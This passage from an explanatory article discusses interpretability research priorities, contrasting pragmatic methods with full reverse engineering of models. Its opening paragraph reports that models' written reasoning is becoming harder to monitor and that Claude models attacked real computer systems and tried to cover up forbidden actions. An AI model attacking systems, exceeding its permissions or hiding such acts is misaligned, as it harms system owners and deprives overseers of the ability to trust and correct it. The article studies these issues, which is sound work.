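DeepMind's account focuses on disappointing results, while Lindsey begins by explaining why interpretability is increasingly needed. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such incidents often means working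 out what the model was "thinking" at the time, and Lindsey's team has contributed to several investigations.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities, but alongside monitoring and investigations it still does basic research on how models think and how training generalises to new situations. It now studies these questions at several levels of abstraction, whereas the earlier programme concentrated on decomposing models into components.

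### The case for full understanding

Many researchers still pursue the older aim. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. It lists Chris Olah in the second group, along with Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun, who work on splitting weights. These estimates predate Anthropic's update, and the two groups overlap, since Lee Sharkey is listed in both.

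One argument for the older aim is that nobody can plan a scientific breakthrough around its uses. A commenter on DeepMind's post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that AI can become much safer without a deep theory of intelligence. The history of science has many examples supporting both sides, so the analogy doesn't show how a particular team should spend the next two years.

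*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically to the choice of tests. It argues that interpretability methods require the extra work of looking inside a model but have to compete with methods that don't. Researchers then keep whatever beat the alternatives, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. On this view, natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace an explanation back to a part of the activation and the explanation may be made up.

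The objection has some merit. A proxy task needs a known target, and simple probes do best when the target is known. Researchers who judge methods by such tasks could therefore reject one whose main strength is finding things nobody had thought to look for. DeepMind's team partly allows for this by keeping exploratory projects and by counting the discovery of unexpected hypotheses as a use of dictionaries.

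But full understanding also needs a test, because researchers can easily persuade themselves that they understand a model. Predicting mistakes before anyone has observed them is a good test, and it can also be used to compare interpretability with other methods. The circuit for closing lists in the small transformer with mostly zero weights passed such a test. It would be strong evidence for the ambitious programme if researchers used a large model's mechanism to predict an unexpected failure that people with only its outputs had missed.
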